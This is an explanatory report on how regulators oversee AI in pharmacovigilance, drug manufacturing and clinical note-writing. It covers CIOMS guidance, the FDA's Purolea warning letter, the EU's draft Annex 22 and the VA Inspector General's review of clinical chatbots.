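| AI orders the queue | 10,000 | Staff read them late | A backlog can delay them past the deadline |
| AI closes unflagged reports | 2,380 | Nobody reads them | The company doesn't learn of its own errors |
| AI drafts, a person signs | 10,000, if signers open the originals | Signers may catch them | Signers may approve drafts without checking |

Even careful signers would struggle to catch errors this rare. Only one draft in 500 is wrong in this way, so someone who signs 50 a day would see one about every two weeks. CIOMS warns that people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones, so reviewers can become worse at catching errors as the model improves. It suggests adding simulated errors to training exercises, among other remedies. For this company, the most useful simulated error would be a serious case with a convincing "not serious" draft.

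### Sampling the unflagged reports

A company that closes reports unread could check a random sample of them. Suppose it reads 300 of the 7,620. Each of the 20 missed reports has about a 96% chance of falling outside the sample, so the company has about a 45% chance (roughly 0.96²⁰) of finding none of them. It might then conclude that the tool misses nothing.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 missed urgent reports, a reviewer would need to read about 1,060 reports, or 14% of the total. A sample of that size would contain only about three of the 20 on average. Sampling can show that the tool misses urgent reports, and roughly how often, but it doesn't find most of them.

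The company therefore needs to decide in advance what it will do when the sample turns up an urgent report. In a very similar case, where an algorithm fails to recognize serious cases, CIOMS suggests that staff could review every case the algorithm classified as non-serious until someone has understood and fixed the problem. For this company, that could mean reading all 7,620, so it needs enough trained people available to do it.

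The company could also search the closed reports for words such as "died", "hospital" and "intensive care", or run a second, independent model alongside the first, an option CIOMS mentions. Either would probably find some of the 20 with little extra work. However, a second model trained on the same past decisions may miss the same reports, and a word search won't catch a report that a patient "spent three nights on a drip". The company would still need the random sample, because only that gives a fair estimate of how many urgent reports remain.

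### Testing the tool before launch

The rarity of urgent reports causes a similar problem before launch. A random test set of 300 reports would contain about 15 urgent ones, and a tool with 96% sensitivity has a 54% chance of catching all 15. The company could easily launch the tool believing that it never misses an urgent report.

Adding more urgent reports to the test set would fix this, and CIOMS accepts that it may be necessary, but it distorts the results in two ways. First, positive predictive value rises when true cases are more common, as with the Hamburg X-rays. On a test set of 500 urgent reports and 500 others, 83% of the reports the tool flags are urgent, against 20% in real use. A manager who planned staffing from the test result would hire far too few readers.

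The other distortion affects sensitivity. If the company finds its extra urgent reports by searching for obvious words, the test set will contain mostly easy cases, and the tool will seem better at catching urgent reports than it is. A company can reduce this problem by having people read a large random sample of old reports, without seeing the tool's output, and using the urgent ones they find. This takes much longer, but it includes the badly written reports that a tool is most likely to miss.

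Many developers report the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number. CIOMS points out that F1 gives false alarms and missed cases equal weight. The company's tool has an F1 of 0.33. A rival tool that caught 400 of the 500 urgent reports with 400 false alarms would score 0.62, but it would miss 100 urgent reports, while the company's tool misses 20. The company's tool is better for this task despite its lower F1, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to read.

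### Language models that write the assessment

Older tools mostly give a score or a category, whereas a large language model can write the narrative, the seriousness assessment and an argument about causality. CIOMS lists early uses such as summarizing case reports, screening the literature and drafting letters that ask reporters for missing details. It advises particular caution because these models can invent convincing details and can give a different answer when run again on the same report.

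Abate and colleagues (2025), whom CIOMS cites, tested off-the-shelf language models on assessing causality in individual reports about COVID-19 vaccines, and called the work a proof of concept. Results for one group of vaccines may not carry over to a company with hundreds of drugs. Errors in assessing causality are also hard to measure. Experts often disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, so when a model and an expert disagree, it isn't obvious which is wrong. Seriousness is easier to check, since the record usually shows whether the patient went to hospital.

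Error rates for the model alone would also leave out the person who signs. Like the FDA, CIOMS recommends evaluating the human and the AI as a team, but it notes that experience with such studies in pharmacovigilance is limited. It would be useful for the invented company to know how many of the 20 wrong drafts its own signers correct during an ordinary working day. It can test this on old records, as in the Drug A example, and compare the signers with people who work without the AI. That comparison is fairer than expecting perfection, because people working without the AI will miss some serious cases too.

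The company should also run the model several times on the same reports. If 15 of 500 reports switch between "serious" and "not serious", the draft classification depends on chance for 3% of them. Automatic scores that count how many words a summary shares with a reference text are less useful here, because a summary that omits only "admitted overnight" would still score very well.

A model's explanation of its own answer is also weak evidence. CIOMS cautions that such explanations may be after-the-fact rationalizations with no direct link to how the model reached its output. It suggests that organizations may prefer links to passages in the source document. If the draft for the man with the ulcer links "serious" to the nurse's words "in hospital", the signer can check it in seconds. A "not serious" draft is harder to support with a link, because the signer has to confirm that nothing in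 the whole report indicates seriousness.

### What CIOMS says about risk and human oversight

CIOMS bases the intensity of oversight on whether an error would seriously harm people and whether the AI works unchecked or together with a person. These criteria are close to the FDA's decision consequence and model influence, and CIOMS reproduces the FDA's risk matrix. Decision consequence is equally high in all three of the company's designs, but model influence is highest when the model closes reports alone, so that design needs the strongest evidence.

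CIOMS also counts wasted effort as a risk. A poor tool can create more work than it saves if staff spend their time checking and repairing its output. This is a realistic worry for drafting, because anyone who properly checks a draft before signing it has to read the original anyway and may save only the typing.

CIOMS says that some human oversight is always required, and that if nobody checks either the individual decisions or the system's overall operation, the organization should justify this with a risk assessment and add safeguards. It doesn't ban closing reports automatically. It also describes "human-in-command", the authority to decide when to use an AI system and whether to use one at all. The concept is useful because someone who signs off on drafts can correct each bad one but usually can't switch the model off.

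CIOMS suggests that companies start with a high share of human review and reduce it as confidence grows, using indicators chosen in advance. The invented company could begin by letting the tool order the queue while staff read everything. After 10,000 reports, staff would have found the 20 misses, and the company could check whether they shared a drug, a language or a type of reporter. It would never collect this evidence if it let the tool close reports from the start. This is the strongest argument for reading everything at first, since no other design measures the tool's misses as part of the ordinary work.

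That evidence applies only to the version the company tested. CIOMS recommends monitoring the system intensively for a period after launch and after each change, and keeping a set of known cases that staff can rerun whenever the system changes. A new drug can also make an old test out of date, since its side effects may not resemble any in the tool's training data.

### The records, and who sees them

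CIOMS recommends that companies document:

- the risk assessment;
- the testing plan, with its acceptance criteria and results;
- the human oversight strategy, including what would trigger more or less checking;
- the plan for reassessing the risks;
- a plan for keeping the work going if the AI fails.

Companies should also record the design of each model version in use, the data used to train and test it, and its results. In the EU, companies declare their use of AI in the pharmacovigilance system master file, the document that describes how they monitor the safety of their medicines.

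Staff should also be able to see which parts of a case record came from AI. CIOMS explains that a safety expert may give less weight to a narrative that software generated than to a doctor's own words. In the longer term, a company that trains its next model on old case records without knowing which ones AI wrote may teach it the old model's mistakes.

Companies keep most of these records under their own operating procedures and show them to the FDA on request, for example during an inspection. For this reason, a footnote to the agency's draft guidance lets companies complete all seven steps of its method for assessing a model without discussing it with the agency first. They remain responsible for meeting the reporting rules whatever technology they use.

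The tool affects which reports reach the FDA within 15 days, so its use is not internal even though the file stays in the company's office. Keeping the file there is practical because the agency could hardly review every change to every company's software in advance. But the first outsider to ask about the tool's miss rate may be an inspector, perhaps years after launch. Companies that want an earlier discussion can use the FDA's Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program, which the agency set up in 2024 to talk with industry about AI and other new technology in this field.

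European regulators take a similar position. According to CIOMS, the European Medicines Agency's 2024 paper on AI says that companies may be able to take a more flexible approach to AI in pharmacovigilance than in other areas, for example when scoring the severity of reports, but are responsible for validating, monitoring and documenting the model's performance. CIOMS expects inspectors to examine AI more often and says they will need technical training to do it well.

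Suppose an inspector finds one of the 20 missed reports, perhaps because the patient's doctor also wrote to the FDA. She will want to know when the company received it, which version of the tool scored it, what the score was, who approved the threshold and whether anyone had sampled the closed reports that month. A company that used the tool to order its queue can show her when a person read the report, even if that was late, but a company that closed reports unread can show her only the software's log and its sampling results. If it sampled 300 reports and found no mistakes, she may reasonably ask why it thought 300 was enough.

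## AI-written documents in drug factories: the Purolea warning letter and the EU's draft Annex 22

Drug factories work from written documents that set out how to make each product and which tests it must pass. A language model can produce a convincing draft in a minute, but factory staff follow these documents, so a mistake in one can end up in the medicine. In the US and the EU, good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules, which exist to keep medicines consistent in quality, cover the documents as well as the machines.

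### What the FDA found at Purolea

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The FDA inspected its factory from 28 to 30 October 2025 and sent the owner a warning letter, number 320-26-58, on 2 April 2026. The letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), states that the company told investigators it used AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures and master production records.

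The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, meaning it hadn't gathered evidence that its manufacturing process reliably gave a product of the right quality. Purolea replied that it hadn't known this was legally required because its AI agent had never told it.

These findings take up a small part of the letter. The table separates them from the other main violations.

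| What Purolea did or failed to do | Rule the FDA cited | Linked to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Did not review AI-written documents for accuracy and compliance | 21 CFR 211.22(c) | Yes |
| Did not validate its processes before distributing drugs | 21 CFR 211.100 | Yes, by Purolea's own account |
| Did not review batch records before release, or make sure that procedures existed and staff followed them | 21 CFR 211.22(a) and (d) | No |
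| Released products without testing them for microbes | 21 CFR 211.165(b) | No |
| Did not test ingredients adequately, and trusted suppliers' certificates without checking them | 21 CFR 211.84(d) | No |
| Made drugs in a building with insects, filth and leaves | Section 501(a)(2)(A) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | No |
| Sold unapproved drugs for shingles and genital herpes | Sections 301(d) and 505(a) of the same act | No |

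Purolea sold untested products from a dirty building and would almost certainly have received a warning letter even if it had never used AI. Its case is therefore a poor guide to how the FDA would treat a careful company. The trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist reports that the letter is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to name AI misuse as a GMP deficiency. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), a lawyer says the action does not mean the agency is against AI.

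The violation was Purolea's failure to review the AI-written documents; the FDA did not identify a wrong number or a false instruction in any of them. Purolea would have broken the same rule if it had copied its specifications from a website and used them without reviewing them.

### How a draft became a controlled record

A draft procedure affects a drug only once the company adopts it, because staff then have to follow it and inspectors can hold the company to it. Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), a factory's quality unit, which approves or rejects materials and products, must also approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Purolea put its AI-written text into use without that check.

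Staff make every batch of a drug from its master production record, so an error in the record can be repeated in all of them. If an AI draft lists 5 grams of an ingredient instead of 0.5 and nobody notices, each batch will contain ten times too much. A laboratory test of the finished product should catch this if the specification sets the right limit. But if the same AI also wrote the specification, and nobody caught that it set the limit ten times too high, the bad batches will pass.

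Another rule, 21 CFR 211.186, which the FDA did not cite in the letter, requires one person to prepare and sign each master record and a second person to check and sign it independently. The FDA's 2025 guidance excludes the drafting of submissions, but the Purolea documents were instructions for making a product, and the rules on those apply whether a chemist or a computer writes the first version.

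The missing process validation shows a limit of document review. A reviewer can check a written specification against laboratory data, but Purolea had no document that would have revealed the missing requirement. It needed someone who already knew what the law requires. A signature from a person who had learned the rules from the same AI agent would have added very little.

### What Purolea has to do, and how much review is enough

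Purolea had already stopped production when the FDA wrote. The agency did not order the halt, though it warned that failure to correct the violations could lead to seizure of products or a court injunction. It gave the company 15 working days to respond, and asked it to:

- list the discontinued drugs and the last day of manufacture;
- explain how it will verify that the unexpired products still on sale meet their specifications;
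- confirm that it will act quickly, for example by recalling products, if complaints or tests reveal poor quality;
- promise to notify the agency before making drugs again.

To satisfy the second request, Purolea has to show that its products meet their specifications. An AI agent wrote those specifications and nobody reviewed them, so the company first has to establish that the limits in them are correct.

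If Purolea resumes production, the FDA advises it to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. If it also uses AI for GMP work again, an authorized member of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The National Law Review reports that Michael Davis, the acting director of the FDA's drug center, later said publicly that the reviewer must be an "expert". The difference between an authorized reviewer and an expert one matters for a company like Purolea, where the person with authority to sign apparently did not know about process validation.

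The National Law Review article, written by lawyers, raises the question of how much review the FDA expects. It suggests that the standard might allow less checking as a tool proves more reliable. Without clarity, it argues, quality staff have no incentive to check less, because they could be held responsible for any errors they miss. The article says a voluntary FDA program to assess such tools would help and is more likely than direct regulation of AI products sold for GMP work.

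Full review is reasonable for documents, because a four-page specification may govern a product for years and a chemist can check every line in an afternoon. It would be unreasonable for the camera in the FDA's Drug B example, where the agency counts measurements on a sample of vials as an independent check. So the phrase "any output" probably shouldn't be read literally beyond the documents and advice that the letter concerns. A warning letter is also addressed to one company and does not create a new rule.

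### The critical and non-critical split in Annex 22

The EU publishes its GMP guidelines as chapters, with annexes on particular subjects. On 7 July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on a new annex about AI. The EMA's inspectors' working group had developed it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international association of GMP inspectorates (RAPS, *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*). The FDA took part as an observer, according to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026) by Drapeau, a consultant who advises drug manufacturers on AI.

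PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers AI in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity (whether records are complete and accurate). It adds to an existing annex on computerized systems, which still applies.

For critical applications, the draft allows only models that are static, meaning they do not keep learning from new data during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always give identical outputs. It therefore says that manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in these applications.

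The drafters did not explain these conditions, but Drapeau offers a plausible reason. When a factory validates a system, it assumes that the system will remain sufficiently like the version it tested. If a camera model catches 95% of bad vials in March and then retrains itself every night, the March result may no longer hold by June. Determinism also helps with investigations, because an inspector can feed in the same image and get the same answer. But that answer can still be wrong, and a deterministic model can reject the same good vial every time.

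Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A company could remove much of that variation by running a fixed copy of a model and having it always choose the most probable word. Draft Annex 22 would still exclude that model, because the draft rules out language models by name.

The draft allows companies to use language models in non-critical work if adequately qualified and trained people are always responsible for making sure the output suits its purpose. It calls this "human-in-the-loop". For this work, companies "may" consider the draft's tests for critical models as principles, but they don't have to apply them.

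The split is close to the one between internal and decision-relevant use, but the word "direct" makes it less clear. A model that rejects vials affects the product directly, while one that drafts the filling instructions affects it only through the person who approves them. The draft annex does not list applications on either side.

### The tests for a critical model

The draft is designed for models like Drug B's vial camera. Suppose the manufacturer wants the camera to replace the people who look for underfilled vials in a European factory.

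**Intended use.** The manufacturer describes what the camera will do and every common and rare variation in the images it will receive, such as bubbles, tilted vials and darker glass. Where relevant, it divides these variations into subgroups, for example by production line or type of defect. An expert in the filling process is responsible for the description, and the manufacturer approves it before testing starts.

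The manufacturer also sets **acceptance criteria** for the model's performance in advance. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so if human inspectors catch 92% of underfilled vials, the camera has to catch at least 92%. This requires measuring the inspectors' performance, which Drapeau thinks most organizations have never done.

**Test data.** The data must cover the full range of the intended use, and each subgroup must be large enough for a statistically sound result. If the camera catches 47 of 50 underfilled vials from one production line, its measured sensitivity is 94%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. The manufacturer would need several hundred underfilled vials from that line to show that the camera matches the inspectors. It also has to verify the labels, for instance by weighing the vials in a laboratory. The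 draft advises against using generative AI to produce test data.

The test data must play no part in building the model. The company must restrict access to the data, log who opens them and keep anyone who has seen them from training the model. If the company is too small for that, someone who has seen the data may work on the training only alongside a colleague who hasn't. The same physical object generally can't be used for both training and testing, so the company can't train the camera on one photograph of a vial and test it on another photograph of the same vial.

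During testing, the system records which features of the data led to each decision. For a camera that checks liquid levels, this could be a heat map showing which parts of the image counted most. If the map shows that the model is responding to a smudge on one line's conveyor belt instead of the liquid level, the reviewers should not approve it, even if its score is excellent.

Where applicable, the system logs the model's confidence in each result. The manufacturer sets a threshold and considers having the model mark doubtful cases as "undecided". Someone can then weigh those vials.

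**Monitoring.** Before launch, the manufacturer puts the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control. If the lighting or the supplier's glass changes, the manufacturer must decide whether to retest the model and justify any decision not to. After launch, it regularly measures the model's performance and checks whether the images still resemble those covered by the intended use.

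Manufacturers have to keep the test data and records, much as they keep other GMP documents. They also need them for models they buy from a supplier, which could be difficult if the supplier regards its test data as a trade secret.

### What human review adds

The EU's draft Annex 22 lets a company test a model less thoroughly if the model only informs a decision that a person makes. The company must then describe that person's responsibility as part of the intended use, monitor their training and consistency as it would for any manual task, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari calls this a trade. He thinks the human side is harder because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that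 a reviewer is consistent.

He describes a European client whose AI tool classified deviations, which are departures from factory procedure. The tool read each description, asked the person reporting it some questions and proposed a risk level, which the quality team then approved. Each proposal looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that one site's deviations were always rated low or medium, though some should have been rated high. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool looked for words such as "sterile" and gave a low score when they were absent.

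This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the mechanism is believable, and a calculation shows why reviewing the ratings individually didn't help. If one deviation in ten at such a site is normally high-risk, a reviewer can learn almost nothing from a single "low" rating. But 40 ratings in a row without a "high" would happen by chance only about 1.5% of the time, so anyone who looked at all 40 together would have good reason to investigate. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. The draft's subgroup tests and input monitoring should both catch this sort of error, whereas carefully reading one proposal at a time may not.

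### The argument over language models

The main objection to the draft is that it bans a technology instead of setting rules according to risk. At a conference in April 2026, Brendan Cuddy, the EMA official who chairs the inspectors' group, described this as one of the most significant themes of the consultation (Paris, 2026, *European GMP Regulations*). Many respondents wanted the rules to depend on how critical the use is, what the model is for, and which controls and oversight surround it.

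They have a good case for some uses. Suppose a language model goes through a 200-page batch record and lists missing signatures, and then a trained reviewer reads the whole record as before. If the model overlooks a missing signature, the company is no worse off than it was without the model. Yet the task concerns data integrity, so a cautious company might conclude that the draft forbids using the model this way. Meanwhile, the draft allows a simple classifier to accept or reject vials by itself, provided that it passes the tests. But reviewers may gradually start reading only the pages on the list, which would weaken the example because the model's output would then determine which pages get reviewed.

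The other side of the argument is that several of the draft's tests are hard to apply to a language model at all. Drapeau sets out four problems:

- A manufacturer can't show that its test cases were absent from the training data if it has no access to those data. A good score may then reflect memory more than ability.
- A language model's account of how it reached an answer may not match the computation, as CIOMS also cautions.
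- The probabilities a model assigns to its words do not measure whether a statement is true, so a confidence threshold may let a fluent error through.
- A vendor that hosts the model can change it without the manufacturer noticing, which undermines change control.

These are better reasons for caution than the variation between answers, because a model that always gives the same answer still has all four problems. Drapeau takes no position on the exclusion, because he expects a qualified person to remain responsible for the final decision whether or not the exclusion survives. He points out that drug companies already depend on workers whose performance varies, and that they train these workers, qualify them for particular tasks and monitor them. He suggests qualifying one person to use one version of one system for one task, and testing whether that person can spot a fabricated reference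 or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. A change to the person, version, system or task would require a reassessment.

His proposal is more demanding than the general AI training it would replace, and it would give inspectors something concrete to examine. But the comparison with workers is imperfect. Ten people tend to make different mistakes, which colleagues have some chance of noticing, while a single model can repeat the same mistake at every site, as Bhandari's client discovered. Drapeau accepts that a reviewer who sees only the finished text has a harder job than an operator who can watch the process, and that automation bias makes that job harder still.

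A ban is also easier for inspectors to enforce. They can find out fairly quickly whether a tool is a language model, but few people yet have the expertise and evidence to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. This supports keeping language models out of decisions they would make alone. The argument is much weaker where an independent measurement or a full human check follows, and the final text would be better if it treated those cases separately.

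### The workshop and the state of the text

The EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. On the event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency says that the consultation had suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI, and that it wanted expert views on "guardrails", safeguards meant to prevent or catch a model's errors. The first day was open, and the drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second.

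The agency asked the experts how reliably guardrails can stop invented data and wrong recommendations, what should happen when they fail, and how much human oversight would still be needed. It also asked whether for some critical decisions no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough. The EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations to present all six topics on the open day. The EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, but the agenda suggests that the drafting group heard the fullest case from the companies that want to use the technology.

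Drapeau reads the workshop as a sign that the EMA is reconsidering the exclusion, though he acknowledges that this is his own inference. The questions partly support him, since the agency would have little reason to ask about guardrails for a technology it had firmly decided to exclude. But the question about decisions that no safeguard could make acceptable suggests that some exclusions may survive. The EMA expected to produce a report on the workshop but does not appear to have published one.

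Annex 22 still appears to be a draft in December 2026. The EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission, together with the revised annex on computerized systems and the chapter on documentation. The EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a 16 June meeting give early 2027 for publication and record a plan to align the annex with the agency's forthcoming general guidance on machine learning. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the draft drew about 1,300 comments, and the text was still the consultation version on 4 November. Until the final text appears, the exclusion of language models is a proposal, and EU manufacturers remain subject to the existing GMP rules.

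### Each rule applied to the other's case

Purolea would not have met the European draft's requirements either. If writing master production records is a critical application, the company should not have used generative AI for it. If it is not, a qualified person should have made sure the documents were suitable, and nobody did.

The two approaches could treat a careful company differently. Suppose a language model drafts a master record and two chemists check every line against laboratory data before the quality unit approves it. The FDA's letter to Purolea allows this. The European draft allows it only if the model's impact isn't "direct". The more sensible reading is that it isn't, because the text affects the product only after people have checked and adopted it, and the draft's examples of critical use are predicting and classifying data. But an inspector could argue that a master record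 determines the quality of every batch, and nothing in the draft clearly rules out that reading.

By contrast, the FDA has not banned any type of model from manufacturing, and its 2025 draft guidance allows for models that keep learning. The table applies both approaches to five cases.

| Case | FDA | EU draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent writes master records and nobody qualified reviews them | Violation | Unacceptable on either side of the split |
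| Language model drafts a master record and the quality unit checks every line | Acceptable | Probably acceptable, if the impact is not "direct" |
| Fixed camera model rejects underfilled vials | Acceptable with evidence that matches the risk | Acceptable if it passes the tests |
| Camera model that keeps learning during production | Possible with planned monitoring and retesting | Should not be used |
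| Language model rates deviations, and the quality team approves each rating | Possible, with evidence and real review | Should not be used if the rating directly affects product quality |

The wording matters most in the last case. If a wrong "low" rating means that nobody investigates a contaminated batch, the rating affects the product about as directly as a camera does, and a quality team that approves each rating without reading the incident report does little to change that. The FDA would have to judge how well the team reviews the ratings. Under the European draft, the company could not rely on that review to justify using a language model for the task.

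## Chatbots and a note-taking tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. Its clinicians have two kinds of AI that can draft notes of patient visits. Ambient AI Scribe, which VA is piloting, listens to the visit and drafts the note. VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, two general-purpose chatbots, draft it from patient information that the clinician pastes in and a typed instruction (a prompt). VA classified the scribe, but not the chatbots, as "high-impact", the federal government's term for AI uses that need minimum safeguards.

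VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), an independent watchdog inside the department, began reviewing clinical use of the chatbots in October 2025. In January 2026 it warned the head of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the part of VA that provides care, that VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains this early warning. The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on 11 June.

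### What the high-impact label requires

The label comes from memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, among other things, human health and safety, or that has legal or binding force over them. An agency that uses high-impact AI must:

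1. test it before deployment and plan how to reduce the risks;
2. complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews and an official signs to accept the risk;
3. monitor its performance and any harmful effects;
4. train and assess the people who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
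7. let users and the public give feedback, and use it.

Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document these practices for every high-impact use, and they must stop any use that doesn't comply. If VA had labeled the chatbots high-impact, it would have had to test tools that all its employees could already open, end their clinical use, or have its chief AI officer justify a waiver. VA therefore had a practical reason not to do so, though the inspectors don't claim this was its motive.

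OMB presumes that AI used for certain purposes, including diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment of patients, is high-impact when it is a principal basis for a decision. An official who concludes that one of these uses doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. VA's 2025 AI inventory listed 367 uses, of which 215 were high-impact. It listed none as presumed high-impact but found not to be, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). VA does not seem to have thought the chatbots needed a written justification.

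VA classes the public chatbot on its website as high-impact, Air Force Times reports, so the chat format can't explain the difference. OMB lets agencies skip the safeguards for small, short pilots that meet certain conditions, but VA put safeguards in place for the scribe anyway.

### What staff used the chatbots for

Two VHA employees had built an application where colleagues could share prompts for the chatbots. VA OIG found 135 prompts there and classed 79 as clinical, of which 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. Most of the clinical prompts were therefore for much the same task as the scribe.

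These figures show what kinds of clinical work staff used the chatbots for, but not how often. Staff chose which prompts to share, and a clinician could use a shared prompt once or many times. VA cannot measure clinical use of the tools. The inspectors also counted 10,997 active users over 90 days on a VA online forum about VA GPT, but many of them may never have used a chatbot for a patient.

VA encouraged clinical use through regular presentations and training on generative AI in care, and it drafted instructions for clinical documentation with VA GPT. But it didn't check the shared prompts or evaluate what they produced, and its advice on writing prompts was optional. One of its AI leaders told the inspectors that the chatbots "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions". That would be a good reason to label them low-risk if VA had told clinicians not to use them for patient care. Since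 VA authorized the tools for patient information and taught clinicians to use them, it is a better reason to test them than to label them low-risk.

### How often AI-written notes are wrong

VA OIG did not test the chatbots' output itself or report any veteran harmed by a chatbot's draft. Its evidence on errors comes from a published experiment. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a version of the language model GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, most of them mock. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, changing the instructions or the steps the model followed. Fifty doctors reviewed the 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

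The reviewers looked for hallucinations (statements the transcript did not support) and omissions of clinically relevant information. They called an error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Number | Rate | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in the notes | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.45% of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts | 286 (17%) |

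The percentages make the errors look rarer than they would to a doctor, who works with whole notes. There was about one major hallucination for every five notes and two major omissions for every three notes. The 3.45% omission rate is a share of everything said in the consultation, including greetings and small talk, so the share of relevant information omitted must be higher. About 30% of the hallucinations reversed a fact, for example by recording that a patient did not have a symptom they had. The treatment plan section contained the most major hallucinations.

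The averages hide large differences between experiments, which used the same model:

| How the model wrote the note | Major hallucinations in 25 notes | Major omissions in 25 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 |
| Model lists the facts first, then writes the note | 25 | 47 |
| Structured prompt with a new template and stricter style rules | 1 | 10 |
| Fixed fields for the record system, after several revisions | 2 | 0 |

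The second method produced six times as many major hallucinations as the first. A clinician writing her own prompt might well choose it because it sounds careful, and she couldn't discover the problem from a few drafts that read well. The difference is the study's most useful result for VA, which let its staff write and share prompts that nobody had tested. VA OIG draws the same lesson and suggests a systematic way to refine prompts and test their error rates.

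The study doesn't show that AI notes are worse than human ones. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions each, more than the AI notes in their own best experiments. Notes that clinicians wrote from the study's transcripts contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

These rates may not apply to VA. The study tested one model from 2023 on a small set of transcripts, and its authors all worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product writes clinical notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of AI medical summaries, gives a range of published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and this study's rate is the lowest. A range that wide probably reflects differences in tasks, models and definitions as much as in quality. VA would have to test its own tools and prompts to learn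 its own rate.

### Untagged notes and an empty search

Suppose a veteran tells his doctor that he had two seizures last year. The doctor drafts the note with a chatbot, which writes "no history of seizures", and she signs it without noticing the error. Three months later a psychiatrist reads the note and prescribes bupropion, an antidepressant that people with a seizure disorder should not take. The veteran has a seizure. The psychiatrist truthfully says that he checked the record, and the hospital reports a medication error.

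That report would not mention AI, because nobody writing it would know that AI was used. Once the doctor pasted the draft into the record, it looked like any other note. VA cannot find out afterwards which records its staff created with AI.

VHA records medical errors and near misses in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year. VA OIG searched it for any mention of AI and found none. The search would probably have found none even if AI had harmed patients, because the system had no category for AI among the causes that staff could select. The AI lead at VHA's National Center for Patient Safety said that a safety manager may choose a category based on what happened to the patient and never identify the chatbot's role.

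A search that finds no mention of AI can rule out little. Suppose that AI-written notes contributed to 100 of a year's 180,000 reports. If each of those 100 reports had a 1% chance of mentioning AI, the chance that none of them did would be about 37%. If each had a 5% chance, it would be less than 1%. An empty search is therefore reassuring only if staff usually recognize AI errors, and without tags they have little to help them do so.

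The search also covered every kind of AI, not only chatbots. VA's inventory includes tools that help analyze medical images and estimate disease risk. It would be surprising if none of these had ever played a part in a reported event, so the result probably reflects what staff write in their reports more than it reflects the tools themselves.

Tagging notes drafted with AI would help most after VA discovers a fault. Suppose an update in March makes a chatbot more likely to drop the word "no" from its drafts, and someone notices in June. VA could use the tags to find the notes staff drafted with that chatbot after the update and have clinicians check them. Without tags, it would have to check every note from those three months or leave the errors in place. Tags would also let VA compare the rate of safety reports for AI-drafted notes with the rate for other notes, which it can't do now.

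Tagging is harder for a chatbot than for the scribe. The clinician copies the text from one program to another, so the record system may not be able to distinguish pasted AI text from a pasted laboratory result. VA could ask clinicians to tick a box, but busy clinicians will sometimes forget. If VA keeps the chatbots' logs, it could also compare notes with them, but this would fail where clinicians rewrote most of the draft. An imperfect tag would still have given the psychiatrist in the example a reason to ask the veteran directly about seizures.

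### VA's case and the Inspector General's reply

VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and emphasized the user's responsibility. The comparison is partly fair. A doctor who looks up a dose online is responsible for checking it, and no hospital tests every search she might make. VA likewise could not test every use of a general-purpose chatbot in advance, because it accepts any request. After the January warning, a VA official told Nextgov that "clinicians only use AI as a support tool" and that VA staff always make the decisions about care. VA could also argue that clinicians without an approved chatbot might paste patients' details into a public one.

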